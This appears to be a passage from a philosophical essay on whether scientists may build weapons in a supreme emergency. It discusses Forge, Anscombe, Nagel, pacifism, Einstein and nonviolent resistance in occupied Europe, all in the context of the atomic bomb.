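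Forge's distinction reverses the usual view that research is more innocent than production. Science accounted for a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost, but the knowledge it produced is what lasted. Forge notes that the thermonuclear weapons in today's stockpiles still rely on implosion, the method Los Alamos developed for its plutonium bomb.

His main example of lost control is Szilard, who had pressed for the research but could not stop the Americans from using the bomb on Japan. Frisch and Peierls lost control even sooner. Reed recounts that, because they were refugees, they could only advise the committee that the British government set up to consider their memorandum, not sit on it. Five years after warning that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, they both watched the first test in New Mexico.

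Forge defends the sixth premise well, though it may seem the least plausible. President Reagan presented the shield against Soviet missiles he proposed in 1983 as a defence, but the Soviets feared that the United States would strike first and use the shield to stop their surviving missiles. Precise weapons do not solve the problem either, since a bomb accurate enough to spare a hospital is also accurate enough to hit one. Weapons kept as a deterrent can also be put to other uses. The United States kept cruise missiles in Europe to deter the Warsaw Pact, then rearmed some of its stockpile and used it in the Gulf Wars.

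In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), Forge allowed exceptions to the ban where there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. He took a stricter view in *Designed to Kill* (2012), which includes a chapter on wartime weapons research and supreme emergency in the Second World War. He concludes in the book that every attempt to justify taking part in weapons research fails, so a supreme emergency is no exception.

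Forge gives a further reason in *The Real Costs of War*. Designing weapons is wrong unless something justifies it, so a designer needs the justification when she decides to take part. She cannot know then how much harm the war will do or prevent, and a good outcome later does not justify her decision. Forge concedes that people can sometimes estimate this well, but he thinks they can do so only in short wars fought with overwhelming force, when nobody needs a new weapon or has time to design one.

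### Objections, and the case of radar

Galliott objects that Forge's position is too demanding and would condemn technology in general. Cars kill people, but we regulate them rather than forbid anyone to design new ones. Forge replies that he holds designers responsible only for an artefact's primary purpose. A terrorist can drive a truck into a crowd, but the designer made it to carry goods. Only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. This answers the objection, which David Resnik had also raised in a review of *Designed to Kill*.

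Galliott's stronger objection is that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility. Forge first replies that designers are not necessarily responsible for each killing with their weapons, and that nobody could blame Paul Mauser, who designed a German rifle in 1898, for the massacres that German units carried out with it after 1941. He says a designer is responsible for particular killings if she had reason to expect her weapon to be used in that conflict. Yet later in the exchange he holds Kalashnikov partly responsible for the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, while granting that Kalashnikov could not have foreseen it. The earlier, narrower rule is more plausible, and it still makes the scientists who kept working at Los Alamos in 1945 responsible for the killings, because they had every reason to expect their bomb to be used in that war.

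The more important disagreement is over whether refusing to design weapons can be wrong. Forge holds that failing to prevent harm is not morally blameworthy, so a designer can always avoid wrongdoing by refusing. Galliott thinks that people with the skill to prevent harm may have a duty to use it, and that if responsible designers withdraw, less reputable ones may do the work. In ordinary times one designer's refusal makes little difference, because there are usually other designers and rifles are already plentiful. In a supreme emergency, refusing may mean leaving a people to be exterminated. If refusing also needs a justification, uncertainty about the future counts against refusing as well as against building.

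Forge lists Robert Watson-Watt, who developed radar in Britain before the war, among the researchers who worked because their country faced a dire threat. In 1940, radar stations helped British fighters find German bombers, and helped prevent the invasion that Walzer assumes might come. Later in the war, radar sets on British bombers helped them find German cities in the dark. Forge is therefore right that even radar was not purely defensive, but it is very hard to believe that Watson-Watt should not have developed it.

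In 2007 Forge counted the equipment needed to use weapons as part of weapons research, so he cannot easily exclude radar on the grounds that its primary purpose is to detect things without narrowing his argument. It is better to admit that some military research is justified and ask why. Radar met a danger that was close, it was ready in time, and most of the harm others could do with it also required bombs. The atomic bomb was ready too late for the danger that prompted it, and anyone who had the design and the material could destroy a city.

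Forge himself made a concession of this kind in 2007, when he suggested that scientists might do weapons research if their country faced an immediate threat of aggression, provided they formed a collective and kept the patents. They would license the work to the state until the threat had passed, and then any remaining weapons would be destroyed. He admitted this might be utopian. He does not repeat the proposal in his exchange with Galliott, where he says a moral person will not do weapons research at all.

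The concession is more useful than the total ban because it means an emergency builder owes everyone else a way to end the work when the emergency ends. But few weapons could meet its terms. Kalashnikov began his research in 1941, when the Germans were deep inside the Soviet Union, and had his rifle in 1946, after they had gone. Szilard did patent the chain reaction, in 1934, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but this gave him no say over the bombing of Hiroshima.

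In a 2021 review of Forge's later book *The Morality of Weapons Research*, Alex Leveringhaus called weapons research a "formidable challenge" for practical ethics and left open how to meet it. Forge's fourth premise is the hardest part of that challenge for anyone who wants to build weapons only for the length of an emergency. The Americans could have dismantled their unfinished bombs when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but they and others would still have known how to make them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Peierls's group at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb that June, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of it four years later.

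## The absolute prohibition on killing the innocent

Forge objects to weapons research because designers cannot control what other people will do with a design. Anscombe's objection to the atomic bomb is simpler. She held that choosing to kill innocent people is murder, and that nobody may commit murder for any reason, even to defeat Hitler. If she is right, Walzer is wrong to allow an exemption for emergencies. But a physicist who builds a bomb does not himself kill anyone, so an absolutist needs a further argument that he may not build it.

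### The pamphlet of 1939

Anscombe was an undergraduate at Oxford when Britain declared war on Germany. She and a fellow student, Norman Daniel, wrote a pamphlet, *The Justice of the Present War Examined*, in which they argued that Britain's war was unjust. *The Influence of Victor White and the Blackfriars Dominicans* describes the pamphlet as faithful to the views of the PAX Society, one of three Catholic societies that influenced her as a student. In the opening lines, which appear in The Catholic Thing's *Just war* (2010), Anscombe and Daniel accept that Britain is fighting "evil things" but deny that an enemy's hateful deeds make a war just.

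Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, sets out the pamphlet's seven conditions for a just war. Anscombe and Daniel thought Britain met some of them: the invasion of Poland was a just occasion, the government was a lawful authority, victory was a reasonable hope, and there was perhaps no peaceful way to right the wrong. But they doubted that the government cared about Poland, and they saw little hope of a just and lasting peace. Their forecast was half right, since peace lasted in western Europe but Poland spent decades under Soviet domination.

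Anscombe and Daniel objected mainly to the means of fighting the war. Stuchlik (2024) points out in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* that the British government had threatened to bomb German civilians if Germany bombed British ones first. Anscombe and Daniel made rightful means one of the conditions for going to war at all, so they held that a government that planned to attack civilians was fighting an unjust war as a whole. On the usual view, a war can be just even if some of its raids are not.

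They also considered a nation that could survive only by sinning, and concluded that "we must choose to be destroyed." Deng believes Anscombe would have said the same if killing civilians had been the only way to prevent a Nazi victory.

### Who counts as innocent

In 1956 Oxford decided to give Truman an honorary degree. Anscombe, by then a tutor at Somerville College, spoke against it to her colleagues but lost. Only three or four of them joined her, according to Oxford University Press' *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war*. She gave her reasons in *Mr. Truman’s Degree* (Anscombe, 1956), a pamphlet she printed privately and sold for a shilling.

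Anscombe uses "innocent" to mean "not harming", regardless of whether a person is good or deserves blame. Soldiers may attack a conscript who hates the war, because he is fighting. Once he surrenders he is harming nobody, and killing him is murder. A sleeping soldier still counts as harming, because the word can describe his role as well as what he is doing at the moment. People who supply an army with the means of fighting count too, but a farmer whose wheat may feed the troops does not. Anscombe admits that the line is hard to draw in places, but denies that this creates any doubt about clear cases, such as the children of Hiroshima.

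*War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961), an essay for a Catholic collection on nuclear weapons, changes the definition slightly. People now lose their innocence if they are engaged in "an objectively unjust proceeding" that the attacker has a right to stop. The 1956 wording seems to allow soldiers on both sides to attack each other, since both are doing harm. Under the 1961 wording, soldiers who fight justly remain innocent, and an aggressor who kills them is a murderer. This brings Anscombe closer to McMahan than to Walzer. The change makes no difference to the bombing of cities, because most people in a city are innocent under either definition.

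### Murder depends on intention

For Anscombe, the number of dead does not decide whether a killing is murder. Attackers who bomb dockyards as carefully as they can are not murderers, even though they may know as a statistical certainty that innocent people will die, but someone who kills a single child to frighten a town is. Because Anscombe says that attackers may be certain of the deaths, she cannot share Deng's view that the doctrine of double effect excuses only deaths that nobody could foresee.

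But she does not excuse everyone who can claim a military target. She prints a letter from a Dutch correspondent about the British bombing of the sea dykes in Zeeland, which was meant to trap retreating German troops and drowned civilians. She thinks an attacker who is unscrupulous about the risk to civilians can be a murderer even if he does not aim at them.

Anscombe also considers attackers who can reach their target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people. She says they commit murder and cannot claim these people died by accident. Dropping an atomic bomb on a town to destroy an arsenal is such a case. Her case against Hiroshima therefore does not depend on showing that American planners wanted the civilian deaths for their effect. In the 1961 essay she mocks people who try to change what they intend by making "a little speech" to themselves about what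 they mean to be doing. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him that the victims of the two atomic bombs only happened to be in the way.

Stuchlik uses Anscombe's unpublished papers to reconstruct the theory behind these judgements. Anscombe rejects the common assumption that "murder" just means wrongful killing. On that definition, everyone agrees that murder is wrong, and a defender of the Hiroshima bombing need only deny that it was murder. In her account, a murderer is someone who causes a death and has no answer that clears him of guilt for it. "I did not know the drink was poisoned" may clear him, and so may "I had no duty to prevent her death," but "Killing her saved five other people" never does. Someone who offers that last justification should admit that he is arguing that murder can be justified.

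She calls the intentional killing of the innocent the "hard core" of murder. Some unintended deaths also count as murder, such as when a man burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside. Others do not, and many cases fall in between.

Anscombe's definition clarifies her disagreement with her critics but does not settle it. McMahan thinks a person can be morally justified in wronging an innocent victim if enough is at stake. Stuchlik grants that this position is coherent, so refuting it takes more than an analysis of the word "murder".

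Stuchlik disagrees with Anscombe about some unintended deaths. In one of her examples, a caver is stuck in the mouth of a cave while water rises behind him and threatens to drown his companions. They can blow him up with dynamite or open another exit by moving a rock that will roll down and crush his head. Using the dynamite is plainly murder. Anscombe thinks moving the rock is murder too, because the situation makes his death certain or nearly certain. Stuchlik replies that this principle would also make it murder to bomb many military targets with civilians living nearby, and Anscombe allows such bombing. He is right that her two positions are hard to reconcile. A physicist who hopes his bomb will fall on an arsenal would have a stronger defense under Stuchlik's looser view, but he would still have to explain how a bomb that destroys a whole town could be aimed at the arsenal alone.

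### Why Anscombe was not a pacifist

Anscombe thought pacifism was false. She argued that laws need force behind them because some people will fight to the death rather than obey, and that the authority that puts down violent criminals at home must also be able to resist enemies abroad. As Feser (2025) explains, she thought the important question was who was in the right, not who struck first, and she approved of Britain's use of force to suppress the slave trade. She also wrote that the plight of the Jews under Hitler would have been a reasonable cause for war.

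Anscombe thinks a government may order deliberate killing, but only of people who are doing harm. She denies this power to private people, who may use enough force to stop an attacker when defending their own lives but may not aim to kill him. Walzer struggled to explain why a community may kill bystanders to save itself when an individual may not. Anscombe does not have this problem, because she thinks neither may do it.

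She also thought pacifism did harm. If people believe that all killing in war is wicked, and also that they cannot avoid war, they stop distinguishing between kinds of killing. She compares them to a swindler who says he respects absolute honesty but that it would mean owning no property, and so goes on swindling. Her evidence is mostly remarks she had heard. It does not show that pacifism caused the bombing of cities, which British air force officers had favoured since 1918 for military reasons. But people did reason this way. During the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) noticed in *War and Massacre* that people discussing war crimes often assumed that anyone who was not a pacifist must accept every kind of slaughter.

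### "The root of all evil"

Truman's defenders said the atomic bombs had saved a huge number of lives. Anscombe agreed that they probably had, "given the conditions". Without the bombs the Allies would have invaded Japan, and soldiers, prisoners and civilians would have died in large numbers. But the Allies had created those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender, even though Japan had twice asked Stalin to mediate. Anscombe called this demand "the root of all evil", and Walzer later made much the same argument.

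Her objection to demanding unconditional surrender goes back to the 1939 pamphlet. The Oxford University Press article quotes the pamphlet's claim that a just war must aim to right specific wrongs, and that righting them must be enough for peace. An enemy facing a limited demand can end the war by meeting it. Unconditional surrender means laying down one's arms and accepting whatever the victor decides. An enemy will usually fight on rather than agree to that, and the side making the demand then looks for more violent ways to force a surrender.

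The argument is strong against the bombing of Japan but weaker against the bombing of Germany. Roosevelt announced the demand for unconditional surrender in January 1943, almost a year after Britain ordered its bombers to aim at built-up areas. Anscombe admitted that she could not form a strong opinion on whether Germany's defeat would by itself have brought down Hitler's government. And the danger of 1940 came from German conquest, so changing Britain's war aims would not have removed it. Her argument explains why Truman's choice was a false one, but it does not show that every such choice is false.

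### Nagel on what we do to people

Anscombe treats the ban on killing the innocent as obvious to most people and also commanded by God. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher whose paper was strongly influenced by her, looked for a reason for it that does not depend on religion. He contrasts utilitarianism, which gives priority to what will happen, with absolutism, which gives priority to what one is doing.

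An absolute rule could not simply forbid causing an innocent person's death, because sometimes every choice leads to one. Suppose a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients. Whichever she treats, the other will die, but she will not have killed anyone. Nagel concludes that absolutists forbid doing certain things to people, not bringing about certain results. They must never commit murder, but they need not do whatever it takes to prevent it, since that duty could justify one murder whenever it prevented two.

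Nagel does not rely on double effect to decide which killings the prohibition covers. Suppose an air force bombs a village of a hundred people because twenty of them are guerrillas. A defender of the bombing can say that the pilots were attacking the area where the guerrillas were, and that the other eighty people died as a side effect. Nagel thinks it is clear without any such analysis that the pilots slaughtered the villagers.

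Nagel explains the prohibition by arguing that hostility must be directed at its true object. If a taxi driver overcharges a passenger, the passenger can argue about the fare but should not mock the driver's accent or flatten his tyres. Likewise, a soldier may shoot at someone who is throwing grenades at him, because he is responding to the threat that person poses. He may not stop the attack by machine-gunning the grenade thrower's wife and children, who are standing nearby. Nagel calls this "Hiroshima on a smaller scale". The people of Hiroshima were not the threat, and the Americans attacked them to get at their government.

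He applies the same principle to soldiers. They are a threat because they are armed, not because they eat or need medical care, so it is wrong to shoot their medics. He objects to weapons of mass annihilation because they cannot be directed at whatever makes someone an enemy. He doubts, however, that a technology determines how people use it.

Nagel also suggests that anyone who treats a person terribly should be able to justify it to that person. A rescuer who leaves one victim behind in a fire can tell that victim that he has to save the others. But Nagel thinks nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by telling them that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. He admits that a utilitarian would be willing to offer that justification if enough lives were at stake, so the test does not refute utilitarianism. It still expresses many people's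 objection to the bombing, that the victims were merely a way of putting pressure on someone else.

### When no course is innocent

Nagel differs from Anscombe in that he calls his defence of absolutism "somewhat qualified". He thinks people should keep to the prohibition unless the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". If they are, keeping to it may become impossible, but someone who breaks it still cannot claim to be justified. "It does not become all right," he writes. He therefore disagrees with philosophers who think the prohibition has a limit beyond which killing is right.

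Nagel has in mind cases such as a weak people facing annihilation or enslavement by a stronger one. A person can get into a moral blind alley through his own fault, for instance by becoming engaged to two people, so that he must break a promise whatever he does. Nagel thinks circumstances, or someone else's wickedness, may put someone who has done nothing wrong in the same position. Then both killing the innocent and refusing to kill them would be wrong.

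Anscombe held that refusing to commit murder is never itself murder, so a person can always avoid that guilt. She thought people should calculate what is best, but only among the choices that God's commandments leave open. In 1958 she wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who thought it an open question whether a court might execute an innocent person, because "he shows a corrupt mind" (quoted in the Catholic Herald). This does little to answer someone who asks because millions of lives depend on it.

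Nagel describes the position of Britain's leaders in 1940 better than Anscombe does, but he gives them less guidance because he cannot say which wrong they should choose. His conditions give some guidance to people deciding whether to build a bomb for use on cities. Under those conditions, they had to be extremely certain that the disaster would happen without the bomb. In 1942, nobody in Washington or London knew whether Germany was building one.

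### Helping someone else to kill

Catholic theologians use the idea of cooperation to judge people who help with another person's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongful aim and material if he does not. Formal cooperation in murder is always wrong. Material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a strong enough reason for it. He needs a stronger reason if the crime is grave, if his help is closely connected to it, or if the criminal could not commit it without him.

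A locksmith who unlocks a shop for burglars in return for a share of the goods cooperates formally in the burglary. If he only sells them tools, suspecting what the tools are for, he cooperates materially. A bus driver who takes the burglars across town also contributes, but so remotely that he hardly needs an excuse.

People can abuse the distinction by claiming not to share an aim they knowingly serve. In the 1961 essay Anscombe rejects as absurd a seventeenth-century doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master so long as he does it only to avoid losing his job. The servant may not care whether the burglary succeeds, but he knows he is helping his master commit it.

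She says little about people who build weapons, but she judges them severely. She complains in 1956 that factories now make weapons "whose sole point is to be used in massacre of cities", and that the people responsible have them because they are murderous. That charge may be true of a government that orders a bomb for that purpose, but it does not fit Frisch and Peierls, who wanted a bomb to deter Hitler and doubted that Britain should ever drop one.

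Other parts of her work count more clearly against the builders. She thinks a person can share in the guilt of a massacre by praising or defending it, which is why she opposed the degree. If an Oxford don could share in the guilt of Hiroshima by doing so eleven years later, it is hard to see how someone who made the bomb for that purpose could escape it. She also treats people who supply the means of fighting as engaged in the harm. They are not necessarily guilty, since a munitions worker may be serving a just cause, but they cannot claim to have nothing to do with the fighting.

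### Three physicists

Suppose three physicists work on the bomb for different reasons. One wants the Allies to drop it on German cities so that Germany will surrender. He shares the aim of killing innocent people, so his cooperation is formal. On Anscombe's view no emergency could excuse him, and his intention would be murderous even if the war ended before anyone used the bomb. Wanting this only if Germany bombs a city first would not excuse him either, because a conditional intention to kill innocent people is still an intention to kill them.

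Another physicist wants the bomb only to deter Hitler, as Rotblat did, and hopes that nobody will explode it. If he wants his government to truly intend to destroy German cities in retaliation, because he thinks an insincere threat would fail, he shares that intention and cooperates formally. If he wants only to leave his government the choice of making a threat, he cooperates materially in whatever it later does. His work is close to the possible wrong and hard to replace, and the wrong would be very grave, so he needs an exceptionally strong reason to do it. Preventing Hitler from having the only atomic bomb is such a reason, but only while the physicist has good grounds to fear a German bomb and to believe that his leaders want their own for the same purpose. Rotblat had this reason when he joined the project and lost it when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb.

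The remaining physicist wants only to find out whether a bomb is possible. In 1939 no Allied government had decided to bomb a city with one, so he was not yet helping anyone to do wrong. A bomb might have proved impossible, and his country had good reason to find out what Germany could do. His research is by far the easiest to defend, even though other people could use a positive result long after the danger had passed.

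Rotblat thought the same curiosity was the most common reason for staying at Los Alamos, but it was a much worse excuse in 1945. A physicist who prepared the test bomb that July out of curiosity, knowing that the next bomb was meant for a Japanese city, was in much the same position as the servant holding the ladder. Those who did not care what the army would do with the bomb also resemble Anscombe's arsonist, although other people still had to decide to use it.

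An absolute ban on killing the innocent therefore rules out building the bomb with the intention that someone should use it on a city, but it does not rule out building it in every case. Without that intention, the builder has to weigh his reasons for helping against the harm he might help to cause, and a greater danger strengthens those reasons. Anscombe can accept this, since she says that people often have to weigh consequences where no absolute prohibition applies. So an absolutist cannot dismiss the threat of a Nazi bomb as irrelevant to what physicists should have done in 1942.

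### If refusing lets Hitler win

Suppose it is 1942 and the Allies' fears are correct. Hitler will have an atomic bomb in two years, and he will use it to force a peace that leaves him in control of Europe, where he will finish murdering the Jews. Only an Allied bomb, and a willingness to use it on German cities, can prevent this. The Allied project cannot succeed without one particular physicist, who refuses to help because he will not take part in killing the innocent. As a result, far more innocent people die than the Allied bomb would have killed.

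It seems strange that a rule protecting innocent people should require him to let more of them die. Others will also suffer more for his decision than he will, since he may be safe in Chicago while people in Warsaw or Amsterdam die because he refused. When Anscombe and Daniel wrote that "we" must choose destruction over sin, they were also speaking for people who had made no such choice, including children too young to make one.

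Anscombe knew this kind of objection well, and in 1956 she made fun of people who asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand was not enough. Her answer about unconditional surrender does not work here, because Hitler, not the Allies, has created the choice. In 1961 she also gave a religious answer, addressed to Catholics who feared that Soviet Communism might destroy the Church. She said that anyone prepared to massacre cities for the Church's sake does not believe God's promises. But the promise she described, that the Church would not fail, does not cover the survival of the Jews of Europe, so even a believer needs another answer to the case of Hitler.

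### Answering for what others do

Absolutists reply that people are responsible in different ways for what they do and for what others do. Anscombe argues that no prohibition could be absolute if people were as answerable for the foreseen results of a refusal as for their own actions. Anyone who refused to do something wicked would then be a murderer whenever an innocent person died as a result. In her view, the person who refuses is not a murderer if they neither aimed at the death nor chose it as a means, and could have prevented it only by doing something absolutely forbidden. Bernard Williams based a related argument on a person's integrity.

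Stuchlik finds a fuller version of the argument in Anscombe's papers. People cause harm by omission only if they could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. If nobody salts the potatoes in a restaurant, for example, the cook has spoiled them but the diners have not, even if the diners could have reached the salt. Anscombe thinks nobody has a duty to save some people by wronging others, so a person accused of letting them die can fully answer the charge by saying "I should have to commit a great wrong".

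This shows that Hitler, not the physicist who refused, would be the murderer, but it doesn't show that the physicist was right to refuse. His answer works only if killing the innocent is still wrong when millions of lives depend on it, which is what the objection disputes. The answer is also weaker for a physicist who wants only to deter Hitler, because his work would not necessarily make him a party to murder. To justify refusing, he needs another reason, such as evidence that the threat would fail or that his government would misuse the bomb.

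Builders might use the same principle in their own defence, arguing that if those who refuse are not responsible for what Hitler does, then those who build are not responsible for what Truman does. But the cases differ, because a physicist who builds the bomb gives Truman the means to destroy a city, while one who refuses gives Hitler nothing. So Anscombe can excuse the refusal and still condemn some of the builders.

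Critics also accuse absolutists of caring more about clean hands than about other people's lives. Nagel replies that murder could not dirty anyone's hands unless it were already wrong, so a wish to stay clean cannot be the basic reason to avoid it. And if killing were justified, the killer would not give up his integrity. Nagel is right, but his reply also counts against an argument in Anscombe's unpublished papers. She says that a person who refuses to do evil may let others suffer or die but cannot defile them, because people can be defiled inwardly only by what they do themselves. Her argument supports refusing to kill only if the killing would already be wrong.

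### Letting the enemy decide

Another reply is that someone who accepts no limits lets a sufficiently evil enemy decide what he will do. Suppose a government would kill innocent people whenever this would stop its enemy from killing ten times as many. The enemy can then make it kill a hundred thousand by threatening a million, or a million by threatening ten million.

Britain's conduct in the war gives this argument some support. When Roosevelt asked the warring governments in 1939 not to attack civilians, Britain agreed with a reservation that Anscombe sums up as "If the Germans do it we shall do it too." She compares this to a boxer who will keep the rules only as long as his opponent does. In her view, the ban on killing civilians differs from a rule of boxing because it holds whether or not the warring sides have agreed to it or made it law. Britain went on to bomb cities on a far larger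 scale than Germany had bombed British ones, and continued long after its survival no longer depended on it.

The argument gives governments a good reason to set firm limits in advance, but it does not show that the limits must be absolute. If a government would kill civilians only to prevent the extermination of a people, only an enemy able to carry out a threat of extermination could manipulate it. Firm limits can also help an enemy. If Hitler had had an atomic bomb and had known that the Allies would never destroy a German city, he would have had less reason to spare London.

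The Allies started building a bomb because they feared Hitler might be building one, not because he was trying to get them to. People who join a project out of fear can still decide beforehand what they will help to make and when they will stop. Rotblat left once there was no German bomb to counter, but few of his colleagues did.

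## Pacifist and conscientious refusal to build weapons

Rotblat joined the bomb project to deter Hitler and left when he learned that there was no German bomb. A few physicists refused to work on it at all. Such a refusal does not require pacifism; Forge, for example, condemns designing weapons without condemning every war. Some pacifists did help, including Einstein, who had called himself one for years before he signed the letter to Roosevelt.

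### What different pacifists would refuse

The strictest pacifists hold that all killing is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* classes such views as absolute, because they admit no exceptions, and notes that people often base them on a religious command such as Jesus's instruction not to resist evil. On this view, it would have been wrong for a physicist in 1940 to work on any weapon, whether a uranium bomb, a rifle or the guns of a fighter plane defending London. Some absolute pacifists allow a person to fight off an attacker and object only to the organised violence of war, but that exception does not cover making weapons for an army.

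The American philosopher Robert Holmes reaches almost the same conclusion from a narrower premise. In *On War and Morality* (1989) he argues that modern war inevitably kills innocent people, that killing them is presumptively wrong, and that nobody has produced a justification strong enough to overcome that presumption. He concludes that modern war is wrong even for the side with the better cause. Holmes need not object to a policeman's pistol, but more accurate bombs would not answer his objection to war, because the war they served would still kill innocent people. His first premise is a factual claim and could fail, since two fleets might fight in mid-ocean without harming civilians, although nobody could have defeated Germany that way.

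The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nuclear pacifists as accepting conventional war but not nuclear war. The peace scholar David Cortright holds a view of this kind, opposing nuclear war absolutely and other wars conditionally. Someone with this view in 1940 could have built tanks or radar with a clear conscience. What he should have thought of Frisch and Peierls's proposal is less clear, because refusing to fight with atomic bombs does not settle whether one may make them to stop Hitler from using his. He would have to refuse to make them if he accepted the wrongful intentions principle, but he might not if he agreed with Kavka.

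Other pacifists judge each war separately. Bertrand Russell, who supported the war against Nazi Germany, described his position in 1943 as "relative political pacifism". He meant that very few wars are worth fighting, and that war is nearly always worse than excited populations expect when it begins. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison had made a similar exception for the war that ended slavery. For pacifists like these, whether a physicist may make weapons depends on the war, and many of them would have allowed it in 1940.

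Some people refuse to fight without thinking that everyone should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of clergy who renounce violence because of their vocation and conscientious objectors who do not condemn those who serve. Critics find this position incoherent, since if war is wrong, it seems wrong for everyone. But it makes sense if the objector is unsure whether war is wrong, or thinks some work is permissible but cannot bring himself to do it.

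Only some of these views condemn weapons work whatever the stakes. Michael Allen Fox, a recent defender of something close to absolute pacifism, accepts the implication that even military action to protect people from acute and systematic rights abuses cannot be justified. His reason is that we should not use immoral acts to stop other immoral acts, including much worse ones. He concludes that people have to find ways of living that do not rely on war. His view is consistent, and it may be good advice for the decades before a Hitler comes to power, but it has little to offer someone in Warsaw in 1942 unless people could have resisted the Nazis effectively without weapons.

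### Einstein in 1933

In a speech in New York in December 1930, Einstein said that if just 2% of the men called up for military service refused, governments would be powerless, because they could not imprison so many. He was recommending refusal as a method, which would work only if enough men refused and governments hesitated to use worse punishments than prison.

In the summer of 1933 Einstein was living on the Belgian coast, having decided not to return to Germany after Hitler took power. A young French pacifist, Alfred Nahon, asked him to speak up for two Belgians imprisoned for refusing military service. Einstein declined. He replied on 20 July that if he were a Belgian he would not refuse service but would enter it cheerfully, believing he was helping to save European civilisation. Otto Nathan and Heinz Norden print the reply in *Einstein on Peace* (1960).

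Einstein told Nahon that until recently, a European who refused military service could assume that this was an effective way to fight militarism. But Germany was now plainly preparing for war, he argued, and Belgium and France could rely only on their armed forces. He thought a German occupation would be far worse than that of 1914. He added that he had not given up his principle and hoped that refusal would one day be useful again.

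Many pacifists thought he had deserted them, but his change of mind was smaller than it looked. He had valued refusal for what it could achieve, so when he came to think it would help Hitler, he no longer had a reason to recommend it. An absolute pacifist could not have reasoned this way, because a duty never to kill still holds when keeping it achieves nothing.

Twenty years later the Japanese philosopher Seiei Shinohara wrote to Einstein to criticise his part in the development of nuclear weapons. Dawn reports that Einstein wrote his rebuttal on the back of Shinohara's letter, without a greeting, and that he tried in their letters to reconcile his conduct with his pacifism. He told Shinohara that he was a convinced pacifist but not an absolute one. He opposed force except against an enemy who pursued the destruction of life as an end in itself. This exception is close to Walzer's first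 condition, that the danger must be horrifying in kind, although Einstein was explaining when one may fight at all, not when one may kill civilians.

### Walzer on war without weapons

Walzer discusses the pacifist alternative in the afterword to *Just and Unjust Wars*. Defenders of nonviolence say that a people can protect its way of life without killing anyone. They make a large concession at the start, that unarmed civilians cannot stop an army from entering their country. Walzer takes this point from Gene Sharp, the American scholar who did most to develop the theory. The civilians let the army in and then make the country ungovernable by striking, boycotting and disobeying. The invader has to bring in his own railwaymen and clerks, and he struggles to run the factories. His soldiers become unpopular policemen who never get the release of an open fight, and they may eventually go home.

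Walzer finds this picture attractive. If it were realistic, he thinks, we would have to judge aggression quite differently, since an invader forces people to fight only if they have no other way to defend themselves. But it depends on the invader limiting himself to curfews, fines and prison sentences. He could instead send soldiers to kill the leaders, torture suspects, and deport whole districts to remote camps. Walzer cites George Orwell's doubt that Gandhi's methods could work in a country where opponents of the government disappear at night and are never heard from again. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart thought that nonviolence had embarrassed many of Hitler's generals, who had grown up with a better moral code, but had only aroused Hitler's contempt.

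The success of nonviolence depends on what the enemy's soldiers are unwilling to do. An unarmed protester in effect asks a soldier not to shoot her because she is not shooting at him, as any noncombatant might. Walzer therefore thinks pacifists harm their own cause when they ridicule the rules of war. Anscombe had complained that pacifism blurs the difference between kinds of killing, and Walzer adds that pacifists, more than anyone else, need soldiers to observe that difference. Against an enemy who doesn't observe it, he calls nonviolence either a disguised surrender or a way for a defeated people to keep some of its values alive.

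He also objects to asking so much of civilians. A general who orders his men to fight to the death at least commands only a limited number of soldiers, while a call for nonviolent resistance whatever the consequences applies to everyone, including the old and the sick.

Walzer's harshest example is Gandhi, who he says advised the Jews of Germany to commit suicide rather than fight back. The advice Gandhi published in November 1938 was less strange. He wrote that in their place he would claim Germany as his home, refuse to be expelled or to accept discrimination, and dare the authorities to shoot or imprison him. He thought that willingly accepting suffering would give the victims inner strength. But the German government wanted the Jews gone, and soon wanted them dead, so their readiness to suffer put no pressure on it.

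### Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands

Pacifists can reply that Walzer compares nonviolence with an ideal of military defence that few countries achieved. Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France all fought in 1939 or 1940, and Germany still occupied all or much of each country. Walzer concedes that no people has ever trained for nonviolent resistance as soldiers train for war. Pacifists also distrust the claim that violence was the only option left. They point out that governments often try a peaceful method once, if at all, before declaring that peaceful methods have failed.

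There is some evidence from the occupied countries. In early 1942, Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government in Norway ordered all teachers into a new Nazi-run association, through which it meant to teach children its ideology. Most teachers refused in writing. The police arrested about a thousand male teachers and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic. The others still refused to join, parents supported them, and within months the government dropped the plan and began releasing the prisoners. Sharp, who studied the episode closely, records Quisling shouting at one group of teachers that they had destroyed everything for him.

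The Danes saved lives on a larger scale. In the autumn of 1943 a German official, Georg Duckwitz, leaked the date when the police would round up Denmark's Jews. Their neighbours hid them, and fishermen took more than 7,000 people to neutral Sweden. The Germans deported fewer than 500, most of whom survived.

A strike in the Netherlands ended very differently. In February 1941, after German police seized some 400 Jewish men in Amsterdam, workers there and in nearby towns stopped the trams, docks and factories in protest. German forces shot several people and broke the strike within days. The deportations began the next year, and by the end of the war the Germans had murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews.

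The Norwegian teachers had leverage because Quisling needed them to run Nazi schools, and he could not do that if he killed most of them. The Danes got people out of Germany's reach without changing its policy, and they could do so only because Sweden was close by and the occupation of Denmark was unusually mild. Where Germany wanted land without the people who lived on it, as in much of Poland, a strike by those people threatened very little that Germany valued.

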